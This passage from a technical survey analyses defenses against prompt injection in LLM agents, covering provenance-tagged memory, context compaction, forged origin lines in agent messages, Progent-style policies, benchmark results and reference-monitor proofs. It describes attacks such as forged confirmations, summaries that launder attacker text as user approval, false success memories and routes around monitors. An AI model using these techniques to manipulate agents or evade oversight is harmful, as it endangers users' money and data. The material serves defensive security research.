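The prompt filter looks for phrases typical of injections, which summarizing had already removed. The content filter looks for risky material such as web addresses and payment terms. It stopped most of the synthetic attacks but also half of the legitimate actions, and it stopped none of the attacks in the second set. Xu and colleagues call that set adaptive because its attacks use indirect wording and split their content across several places. They wrote the attacks in advance and did not optimize them against PPMF, so they are static in the sense used here.

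On its own, the gate has no reliable provenance to check, so it cannot confirm any action and blocks them all. The defense also failed when Xu and colleagues removed the gate but had the memory writer describe each source in the note, with an ASR of 0.967 on synthetic cases using a smaller Qwen model. Zhan, Guo and colleagues similarly found that describing the source in words reduced forbidden actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%, while a separate, correct authority label reduced them to 5.8%.

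A larger test used 726 scenarios derived from real AgentDojo runs, 629 of them malicious. Every attack succeeded without a defense, 51.8% succeeded against the content filter, and none succeeded against PPMF. Xu and colleagues calculate from the 629 failed attacks that the true success rate against PPMF is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation for the 30 synthetic attacks gives an upper bound of about 10%.

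These zeros follow almost directly from the gate's rule. Every malicious case involved a request for a high-risk action with no recorded confirmation, and every benign case had one, so a gate that requires confirmation will separate the two groups perfectly if its code works. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) separates the question of how useful a correct provenance label is from whether the label can be made correct at all, and the tests with intact records address only the first.

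Zhan, Guo and colleagues came closer to addressing the second question. A model identified the message each memory came from, and code then assigned the memory an authority label based on that message's sender. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of memories. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while authorized successes went from 139 to 140. But 0.6% of the labels gave a memory too much authority, which could matter a lot if an attacker learned to cause that error.

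### Missing, relabeled and forged records

Xu and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the records in the 726 AgentDojo scenarios, choosing at random which ones to change.

| Corruption | ASR | Benign success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% of provenance missing | 0.000 | 0.887 |
| 20% of provenance missing | 0.000 | 0.814 |
| 10% of sources relabeled as user history | 0.000 | 1.000 |
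| 10% of confirmations forged | 0.088 | 1.000 |
| 10% of risk labels downgraded to "read" | 0.112 | 1.000 |

When provenance is missing, the trust level defaults to unknown, which is too low for any action in the gate's table. The attacks were already failing, so ASR stays at zero. But the gate also blocks legitimate payments that have lost their provenance. When a fifth of the provenance is missing, about a fifth of legitimate actions fail. Missing records therefore reduce utility rather than security, although an attacker who could delete records could use this to stop the agent from working.

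Relabeling an external source as user history raises it by two levels, but that is one level below user-confirmed, so the gate still blocks every payment, email and deletion that depends on the source. Navigation requires only user history, so the false label would let a web page's suggestion open a saved workflow. The test counted only high-risk actions, so it did not measure this effect.

A forged confirmation gives the attacker's memory the level that a payment requires, so the gate allows the payment. Downgrading the payment's risk label instead lowers the requirement. The payment then counts as reading, for which an external source is enough, so the gate allows it even though the memory's provenance is correct.

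### When the attacker chooses which record to forge

An ASR of 0.088 may look like a mild loss of security, but it is an average over mostly intact records. Let f be the share of malicious cases with a forged confirmation and p the share of those in which the attack succeeds. Attacks with intact records never succeeded, so the formula for the overall breach rate reduces to ASR = f × p:

0.088 = 0.10 × p, which gives p = 0.88

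Most of the forged cases therefore succeeded. For the downgraded risk labels, the same calculation gives 1.12. A share can't exceed 1, so the random selection must have corrupted somewhat more than 10% of the malicious cases, and nearly all of those attacks must have succeeded. The share selected for forged confirmations may also have been slightly below 10%, in which case p is even closer to 1. The gate's rule implies a value near 1, because nothing else in PPMF blocks the attack once the record shows that the user has confirmed.

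Xu and colleagues did not test an attacker who chooses which record to corrupt, so this paragraph infers the risk from their figures. An attacker who can forge one confirmation will forge the one for their own payment, so f is 1 for that attack and the chance of success is about 0.88 or higher, ten times the published ASR. Random corruption is a reasonable model of software faults and lost data, but it badly understates the danger from an attacker with a specific target. If a company finds that one confirmation in a thousand is wrong, the expected ASR is 0.001 × 0.88, or about 0.09%, when the errors are accidental, but about 88% or higher when an attacker can cause the error at will.

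This reasoning doesn't apply to corrupted source labels. Under the gate's rule, the ASR for high-risk actions would stay at zero even if the attacker relabeled every source as user history. The confirmation log and the risk labels therefore need much stronger protection than the source labels. Xu and colleagues recommend append-only logs, signed confirmations and a fixed registry of each tool's risks. They also place forged platform records outside their guarantee, so the stress test measures how much depends on that exclusion.

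### When a summary replaces the user's request

Records can also fail within a single session. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects defenses that derive their policy from the user's request, mainly Progent.

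Progent reads the user's request from a fixed place in the conversation. Its own integrations derive a policy once per session, but the agent then completed only 7 of 60 second tasks because the policy didn't cover the user's next request. Fei and colleagues therefore derived a new policy for each request, which raised the figure to 41. They also recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted its summary of the earlier conversation as a user message, where a policy writer would look for the user's latest request. The summary contains a model's account of documents and tool results as well as what the user said, and the policy writer treats all of it as the user's own words.

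In Fei and colleagues' clearest test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a certain notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and lists a different account as plain data, with no instruction. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policies, 290 of the 320 derived from summaries allowed a payment to the attacker's account, while none of the 80 derived from the user's own messages did. When the newer GPT-5.5 wrote policies from the same summaries, 189 of 320 still allowed the payment. An agent running under the summary's policy paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

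Authorization can also get lost in a summary. Some summaries left out the attacker's account number, but the resulting policy often allowed transfers to any recipient. Of 410 banking policies derived from such summaries, 78 would have allowed the attacker's transfer.

Better summaries would help only against some attacks. Recent models flagged an injected instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, but they rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any policy writer that sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that its policy allows a payment to an account from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability for an attacker's record. Then

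p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two situations. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the policy writer accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker imitates real rent notices perfectly, the distance is zero, and no summary, warning or stronger model can tell the forged notices from the real ones.

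Fei and colleagues instead keep the summary away from the policy writer, though the agent still reads it. Their gate attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and copies the messages unchanged through compaction. Before the policy writer derives a policy, the gate checks that all the messages are present, unaltered and in their original order. If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy that permits nothing.

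The guarantee that the policy writer receives exactly the user's messages or nothing depends on four conditions. Only the real input channel may issue tags, the attacker must not obtain the keys, storage must not change the messages' bytes, and no trusted channel may carry text that the attacker can influence.

Fei and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. Without the gate, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 user tasks. With the gate, and the summary in the same place in the agent's context, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks. When they moved the summary to where tool results go, the agent completed 19 tasks, compared with 27 in a run without compaction. With zero successes in 40 episodes, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The gate also withstood eight kinds of tampering in 608 trials, including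 replaying old messages and omitting a cancellation.

Some coding agents lose the sender's identity before they summarize the conversation. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the compaction components of nine coding agents, with 15 trials each. Five of them first convert the conversation into plain text, where only a written label shows who said what. When a document imitated that label, the summary recorded the attacker's text as the user's standing approval in 87–100% of trials. The other four keep the sender in a separate field that a document can't write to, and the same attack never worked on them.

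Agents then acted on the false approval as often as on a real one, in 5 of 5 runs with a short context and 2 of 5 with a long one. A code check that compared the summary with the user's stored messages caught 77% of the false approvals and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate statements. Codex was among the four programs that passed this test, but Fei and colleagues found that it puts its summaries in the position of a user message. A program can therefore preserve who said what when it writes the summary, then lose that distinction when it puts the summary back into the conversation.

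### An origin written in the message itself

A message between agents may come with a statement of who sent it. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) used the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for passing tasks between agents, to test how much such statements influence a model. The attacking agent asked the target to install a tool that would send back a dummy secret file.

The experiment varied the defender's label and the attacker's message. The label was either weak, identifying the message only as having come through the protocol, or strong, marking it as untrusted with an instruction to the model not to follow its instructions. The attacker either left the message unchanged or added one line claiming that the user had sent it directly. Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on every pairing of three agent programs and five models, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table gives the share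 of runs in which the model failed to refuse, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Agent program | Weak label | Weak label, forged origin | Strong label | Strong label, forged origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

With no label, the rate was 74% on Claude Code and 84% on OpenClaw, so the strong label helped a lot against the original message. On Claude Code, one forged line canceled most of that benefit. On OpenClaw, the forgery made no significant difference under the strong label. The three programs differ in their prompts, tools and permissions, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the different results. The figures overstate the harm, because they include runs where the model agreed to the attack but the program's own restrictions stopped it. Across all 1,200 runs,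 the model failed to refuse in 49.2%, and the secret leaked in 28.3%.

The strong label sometimes blocked harmless tasks too. On Claude Code, one model's success rate at registering a harmless calculator tool fell from 100% to 0%, while another model's stayed at 100%. On OpenClaw, every benign task still succeeded.

Stored memories had an even larger influence. In 320 further runs with one of the models, Han gave the agent a record of a success at the same kind of task, a record of a failure, or both. The model failed to refuse in 81.2% of runs with only the success record and 6.2% with only the failure record, compared with 40.0% in the earlier runs without memory. With both records, the rate was 41–44%, depending on which came first. A single false record of a past success could therefore undo much of a warning label's effect.

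Han concludes that a statement of origin inside a message is part of its content and proves nothing about the sender. In PPMF, by contrast, such a statement would change only the text field c, which the gate doesn't read. Han did not test signed messages, which let the receiver verify the sender, so the results are not evidence against them.

### What a confirmation proves

In PPMF, the most dangerous actions all depend on a record of the user's confirmation. An intact record shows that someone using the user's session approved a request with a certain target at a certain time, but not that the person read the request, understood it or had correct information. Xu and colleagues place attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation outside their main threat model.

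In the rent example, the agent reads the attacker's account number from the notice and asks the user, "Pay the rent to this account?" The user has seen the notice, believes the landlord has changed banks, and clicks yes. The click is authentic, the log is intact, and the record correctly names the user, account and action. PPMF's gate correctly allows the payment, and the money goes to the attacker. None of the proposition's assumptions has failed, since it guarantees only that the outside notice couldn't authorize the payment by itself.

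The record is even weaker evidence of what the user approved if the dialog was vague. A click on "Allow payments?" is very little evidence that the user approved a particular recipient, and a click from someone who approves nearly every prompt is weak evidence even when the details are on the screen. The agent may also have written the question. If it describes the payment as "the usual rent", the user approves that description, but the tool receives an account number that the user may never have seen.

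An approval can also stay in effect after the circumstances that justified it have changed. Xu and colleagues tested only a yes-or-no confirmation and suggest limits on time and amount as extensions. Without such limits, a user's confirmation of a small payment could later count as approval for a much larger one to the same account.

Fei and colleagues' tags have the same limitation. A tag proves only that words arrived through the user's channel, so text the user pastes in counts as the user's own. If the user tells the agent to do what a notice asks, the request is genuine, but whoever wrote the notice decides what the agent does. GPT-5.5 wrote 80 policies from such requests. It saw only the user's own messages, yet 8 of the policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

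Better dialogs could make a user's confirmation stronger evidence. The platform, rather than the agent, could write the question from the exact arguments of the tool call. It could also use the provenance record to state that the account number came from an email and differs from the one the user gave earlier, which would give the user a reason to hesitate. But a person who looks only at a well-made forgery is in much the same position as Fei and colleagues' text-only policy writer, and may have to call the landlord to find out whether the account is real.

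## The assumption that the policy is right and stays right

A monitor gets information about a tool call from trust labels and stored records, but the policy determines whether the call runs. A wrong policy can let an attack through or block the user's work even when every label and record is correct. In Fei and colleagues' rent experiments, the policy was wrong because the model that wrote it had read an attacker's text. A policy writer who sees only the user's own words has a different problem, because those words rarely cover everything the agent will need to do.

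### A rule for a payment tool

Policies for agents usually follow the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. If the user asks an agent to pay this month's rent of $1,200, the policy might contain one rule for the payment tool:

allow "send money" if recipient = the landlord's account and amount ≤ 1,200

The monitor then blocks a payment to any other account, whatever the agent has read. It also blocks the correct payment if the rent has just gone up to $1,230. Because the rule applies to each call separately, it lets the agent pay the rent twice.

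A company can write such rules by hand. People can review them, and a planted email can't change them, but the same rules have to serve every request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that a policy loose enough for every task is too loose to stop attacks, while a policy designed for one task is too strict for any other. An agent needs to send email if the user says "email Alice an update", but if the user only wants a summary of unread mail, sending email is a way to leak data.

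The alternative is to have a language model write a new policy for each request before the agent reads any outside data, as in Conseca, a design by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Conseca generates the policy from trusted context only, and ordinary code then enforces it. An attacker can't influence such a policy as long as the context really is trusted, but the model has to predict which calls the task will need. Shi and colleagues also object that Conseca doesn't verify the policy the model writes.

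Some systems therefore update the policy while the agent works. They rely less on predicting what the agent will need to do, but they also let outside text influence the rules. In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a planning model reads the request and writes down the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for their arguments. Unplanned calls that only read data go ahead automatically. If an unplanned call would change data or contact someone, a second model judges whether it fits the user's intent. If it judges that the call does not fit, the agent has to ask the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests. DRIFT also removes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

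With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 1.4%. But a model also decides which tools count as reading. If it misclassified a tool that sends data as a reading tool, the second model would not judge unplanned calls to it. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' tests, a payment with the risk label "read" got past the memory gate.

### Progent's check on changes

Progent uses all three kinds of policy: standing rules written by hand, a first policy that a model writes from the user's request, and updates during the task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and may set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. Ordinary code lets a call through if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It blocks all other calls and, by default, sends the agent an error message suggesting other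 tools or arguments.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read mail, look up the account and post a message. Once the agent finds the account name, the policy can restrict posts to that one recipient. The agent then reads the recent mail, and one message contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

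Updating the policy takes two steps. A model first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing what the tool returned. If it says yes, it reads the tool's output and proposes a new policy. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing when

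A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To test this, the solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it counts as a widening and needs approval. In the rent example, lowering the limit to $900 is a narrowing, and raising it to $1,500 is a widening because a payment of $1,300 becomes possible. Lowering the landlord's limit to $900 while allowing payments of $5 to anyone is also a widening, even though the largest single payment the agent can make is now smaller.

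In Alice's example, permission to post on Slack and permission to send email are both widenings. Even if the injection fools the model into proposing the email permission, whoever approves widenings can refuse it. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

This guarantee covers changes to the policy. It doesn't establish that the first policy was right. It also doesn't help the approver tell a necessary widening of the policy from a harmful one, since both start with something the agent has read.

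Under the same definition, even automatically narrowing a policy can do harm. Suppose the user says "pay the bill in this file", and the first policy allows payments to any recipient because the request doesn't name one. If an attacker has altered the file, the model may narrow the policy to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect without approval. The guarantee still holds, because the first policy already allowed payments to that account.

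### What produced the 1.0%

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with about the same utility as the undefended agent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o both powered the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, standing rules also allowed harmless tools that only read information. To imitate a careless user, the experimenters automatically approved every widening of the policy.

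With that setting, the solver's verdict made no difference to which updates took effect, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies while reading injected text and is not evidence for the guarantee. Shi and colleagues also tested a policy that stayed fixed after the first draft, which had an ASR of 2.5%. Refusing every update that widened the policy gave the lowest ASR of the automatic settings, and human review brought the ASR to 0%.

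Approving every update did better than never updating because most updates tightened the policy. Only 6% widened it, which Shi and colleagues take to mean that asking a person about those would take little effort. That percentage depends on how often AgentDojo's tasks need something the user didn't mention.

The 0% depends on an ideal reviewer, who never lets the agent pay just anyone and rejects any widening of the policy that adds a malicious address. In the rent example, though, the user couldn't tell that the address was malicious. The tests also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because the agent makes only calls that the task requires.

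### An attack on the policy writer

An attacker who can't get past the rules may still be able to influence the model that updates them. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer. Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, so that the model would add that action to the policy.

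The table gives averages over three runs. The utility figures are for runs under attack.

| Workplace | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

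The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording, meant for the policy writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack. They tested one attack template, on the first eight user tasks in each of three workplaces, and did not try an optimized attack or one that uses only calls the policy already allows. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach. The result is mildly encouraging for Progent, but it is far weaker evidence than the searches with hundreds of queries that broke the model-side defenses.

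The loss of utility is clearer. In the office workplace, no attack succeeded even without a defense, so Progent had none to prevent, but it still halved the number of completed tasks. In banking, it stopped nine out of ten attacks that had succeeded without a defense, without changing utility. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

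AgentDojo's tasks are unusually easy to write policies for. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing outside data. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, require this. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop may refuse to complete an order until the agent enters a code that the shop has just emailed to the user. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20.

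The table gives results with GPT-4o on all 60 tasks and 560 attacked cases. The tool filter is AgentDojo's tool-choosing defense, and PromptGuard2 is a newer version of the PromptGuard classifier.

| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
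| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

A defense that refuses every departure from its first plan can fail at most 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks for that reason, but it fails all 60 of AgentDyn's. In AgentDojo, a tool call that the user's request didn't suggest nearly always comes from the attacker, so blocking unplanned calls separates attacks from legitimate work almost perfectly. In AgentDyn, legitimate instructions can also arrive in a tool's output. For example, a shop may tell the agent to fetch a code, while an attacker tells it to send money. The user mentioned neither action, so the defense blocks both.

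CaMeL writes its whole program before reading anything, so it completed no tasks. Its attack success rate (ASR) of zero is therefore no evidence of its security. CaMeL's designers had reported that it completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

The filters fail for a related reason. Protect AI and PIGuard can't distinguish the shop's instruction from the attacker's, so they remove both. PromptGuard2 lets helpful instructions through, but when it detects an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including the information the agent needed.

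Progent's 6.7% is more surprising, because Progent can update its policy. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the policy writer makes more mistakes when there are many tools, and that these mistakes add up until the policy blocks almost everything useful. Progent completed an eighth as many tasks as the undefended agent. If the policy allowed each step with the same independent probability q, then q^7.1 = 0.125 over 7.1 steps, so q is about 75%. Over AgentDojo's 3.5 steps, the same q would leave 36% of the original utility, but Progent kept nearly all of it there. So longer tasks alone can't explain the collapse, and the policies must also have been wrong more often at each step.

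The choice of model matters too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent completed 25.0% of tasks, about half as many as the undefended agent.

The test put these defenses at a disadvantage in one respect. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li, Wen and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. Progent and DRIFT are designed to hand doubtful cases to a person. With a user available, both might complete more tasks, but with many more questions than one would expect from Progent's 6%. The attack was AgentDojo's stock template, so the low ASRs are lower bounds. Three of the researchers had also built DRIFT, which kept the most utility of the four designs that restrict tool calls.

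### A second run of the same benchmark

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini in *Evolution Under Fire*. The undefended agent completed 27 of the 60 tasks, and half of the attacks succeeded. Progent completed 3 tasks with an ASR of 11.8%, DRIFT completed 9 with an ASR of 2.0%, and CaMeL again completed none. Progent ran with policy updates off, the default in its released AgentDyn version, so its results describe a fixed policy and don't show how much updates would have helped.

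Another defense in the same test, ROPE, did considerably better, letting through 4.3% of attacks and completing 18 tasks, though that was still a third fewer than the undefended agent. ROPE checks where the sensitive arguments of a call come from. For example, it allows a recipient only if the user, or a source the user has authorized, supplied it. A model works out from the request which sources are authorized, but it doesn't have to predict every step of the task.

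Wang, Liu and colleagues' own method searches automatically for a better harness, the program around the model that manages its context and tool calls. The harness they selected completed 28 tasks, one more than the undefended agent, with an ASR of 3.0%. These figures are probably optimistic because the search used the benchmark's own cases to choose among candidates. With another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a harness from the same search had an ASR of 0.9% on the benchmark, but 15 of 82 attacks that the team had evolved against its harnesses succeeded. A harness can therefore have a low ASR on stock attacks and keep the agent useful, but adaptive attacks still get through.

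### Rules for a command line

Progent's rules are precise because a tool like "send money" has separate fields for the recipient and the amount. But many coding agents do nearly everything through one tool that runs shell commands, and a shell command is a single string of text that can read a file, install a package or upload data.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent to this setting. Their version breaks each command into its parts and compares them with a list of permitted operations derived from the user's task. They also built a simpler gate based on CaMeL's principle, with a policy that outside text can't change. They ran five models on up to 200 attacked cases for each defense.

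| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent | ASR, CaMeL-style | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent | Utility, CaMeL-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 35.0% | 31.5% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 30.5% | 31.9% | 23.6% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 63.5% | 55.2% | 71.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
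| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.1% | 9.2% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither defense reduced ASR by more than chance could explain. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. That increase may not be real, because a spending limit cut short many of Sonnet's undefended runs in the main experiment, which made its undefended ASR look too low. Progent reduced utility by about two thirds or more on three of the four models with utility figures.

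The attacks suggest why the rules didn't help. One lowers a package's version number in a project file, and another adds a line to a configuration file. An agent repairing software needs permission to edit such files, and a rule about which files it may change doesn't restrict what it writes in them.

The scoring may also have understated how well the defenses worked. A language model counted a run as compromised if the injection influenced what the agent did or decided, so it may have counted some attempts that the monitor blocked as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own shell versions, and a version by Progent's designers might do better. But a company that installs Progent on a coding agent would also have to adapt it, and the 1.0% from AgentDojo is a poor predictor of how well that adaptation would work.

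### Loosening the policy

A company whose agent completes 4 tasks in 60 will probably loosen the policy until the complaints stop, for example by raising limits, allowing any recipient, or approving wider permissions without reviewing them. The agent becomes useful again, but the published ASR was measured under the tighter policy that the company has replaced.

Progent's code checks the standing rules first, and checks the policy for the current task only if no standing rule allows or blocks the action. If an operator adds one standing rule that allows email to anyone, every task-specific limit on email stops working, including in tasks where the user wanted only a summary.

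Suppose that such changes leave 30% of attacks facing no effective restriction, and that those attacks succeed as often as they did against Shi and colleagues' undefended agent. The ASR would then be 0.3 × 39.9% + 0.7 × 1.0%, or about 12.7%. It would be higher if attackers targeted the tool with the loose rule.

A policy can also become wrong without anyone editing it, such as when the landlord changes banks, a colleague leaves, or a software update adds a tool option that the old rule doesn't cover. When rules block by default, these changes mostly prevent legitimate work, which gives the operator another reason to loosen the rules.

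### Jobs that rarely change

Much of this difficulty comes from asking one agent to do anything a user might request. An agent that pays a company's regular suppliers every Friday needs a few tools, a list of accounts and a payment limit for each. The finance department could write those rules once and review them, so no model would have to guess them from a request.

The experiments offer some support for this. On AgentDojo, Progent's fixed policy, written from the request alone, still reduced the ASR to 2.5% with little loss of utility, because most of those tasks state clearly what the user wants. On ASB, rules that people wrote with additional knowledge of the tasks reduced the ASR to zero. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, banking was the only workplace where Progent did not reduce utility. For a job that stays narrow, the AgentDojo results are therefore more relevant than the poor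 results on AgentDyn.

The list of approved accounts has to change when a supplier moves banks. If the agent may update the list after reading an emailed notice, an attacker can get their own account added by sending a convincing one. If only the finance department may change the list, the attacker can't change it through the agent, but the agent can't pay a new supplier until someone in finance has checked the account.

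## The assumption that every action passes the check

A list of approved supplier accounts protects a company only if a monitor checks every payment against it. If the agent can bypass the monitor by filling in the transfer form on the bank's website, it can pay an account that isn't on the list, even if the policy, the trust labels and the stored records are all correct.

### Three requirements for a monitor

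The reference monitor, the 1970s model for these defenses, must check every access (complete mediation), resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. Otherwise a program could bypass the monitor or rewrite its rules, or nobody could be sure its decisions follow the policy.

Agents make all three requirements hard to meet. A coding agent that may edit any file in a project can rewrite the monitor's rules if they are in the project folder. The code that checks Progent's rules may be short enough to verify, but the language model that writes those rules is too large. Complete mediation is difficult because an agent often has several ways to do the same thing. For example, a rule about the file-editing tool achieves little if a shell command can write to the same file. *Metis* (2026), which describes a monitor for software agents, cites a study that found Claude Code could achieve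 equivalent effects through tools that its permission gate checked differently.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) turns complete mediation into a list that people can check. The design puts ten checkpoints in the agent's software, five that track where data comes from and five that decide whether an action may go ahead. By default, it denies any kind of action that isn't on the list. Some operations still bypass the checkpoints, such as changes to a browser plug-in's state. The design treats data from these operations as untrusted if it later reaches a checkpoint, but this can't stop an action that never reaches one.

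Sometimes no monitor checks the agent's actions. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) by default leave it to the developer to decide whether a particular tool call is authorized.

### A proof about agents that read email

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what some monitors guarantee when every request goes through them. The proof checker Isabelle verified the results, which run to about 31,600 lines. In Dongol's model, a trusted planner fixes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. An interpreter then runs the plan, but the language model may depart from it by following an instruction in something it has read. The monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read.

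The proof assumes a worst case in which the attacker chooses which texts the language model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, and an injected call may include anything in the agent's memory. The proof therefore already covers cleverer injections.

Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model ignores any instructions in outside content. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker input but different secrets, in which the attacker observes different things. The agent is relatively secure if all of its leaks also occur in the reference agent. Dongol uses this definition because noninterference, which says that secrets must not affect anything the attacker observes, would rule out a useful assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting.

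The meeting assistant is still relatively secure if an injection makes it send the user's calendar, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that code, this counts as a leak under the definition, because no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

Two small email summarizers show how a monitor can help. Alice asks her agent to summarize an email, and the plan is to look up her private account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a web-fetching tool that the plan never uses. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the address. In the leaky summarizer, the monitor allows the call and the attacker reads the number from the request. In the fenced summarizer,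 the monitor revokes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, so it denies the call and the attacker observes nothing.

The fence theorem generalizes the second case. It assumes that the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection can call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan is. Before that first read, no injection has reached the model. Afterwards, the monitor denies every injected call with no visible effect, so the reference agent can wait while each one fails. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, inputs and observations.

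If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, the model can send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the model can still send whatever was already in memory. Only a fence in place by the first untrusted read prevents both leaks, but then the agent can't use the revoked tools after reading the email, even to send a reply the user wants.

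The theorem covers fewer cases than its general form suggests. It assumes that each injection causes at most one tool call and that the schedule on which the model obeys is fixed in advance. This excludes a model that decides whether to obey after seeing a secret or the monitor's response. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, so it does not apply to an agent that pays the attacker without revealing anything. It also does not cover the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses every call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare it with.

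Relative security can also accept more than a user would expect. Suppose an agent tells callers whether a guessed PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The basic definition finds no new leak, because a caller could already have told any two PINs apart with some guess, even though one guess reveals far less than the whole PIN. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case, and the fence theorem also holds under it. Neither definition measures utility, so a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure.

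### Seven conditions on the deployed system

The theorems apply to a running system only if it satisfies seven assumptions. Dongol gives examples of violations of five, and the table adds examples for the other two.

| Assumption | Requirement | Example of a violation | Source of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change its steps | The model works from a to-do list in its context and leaves out a step | illustration |
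| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the monitor, which handles requests one by one | The agent has a browser outside the monitor's control | Dongol |
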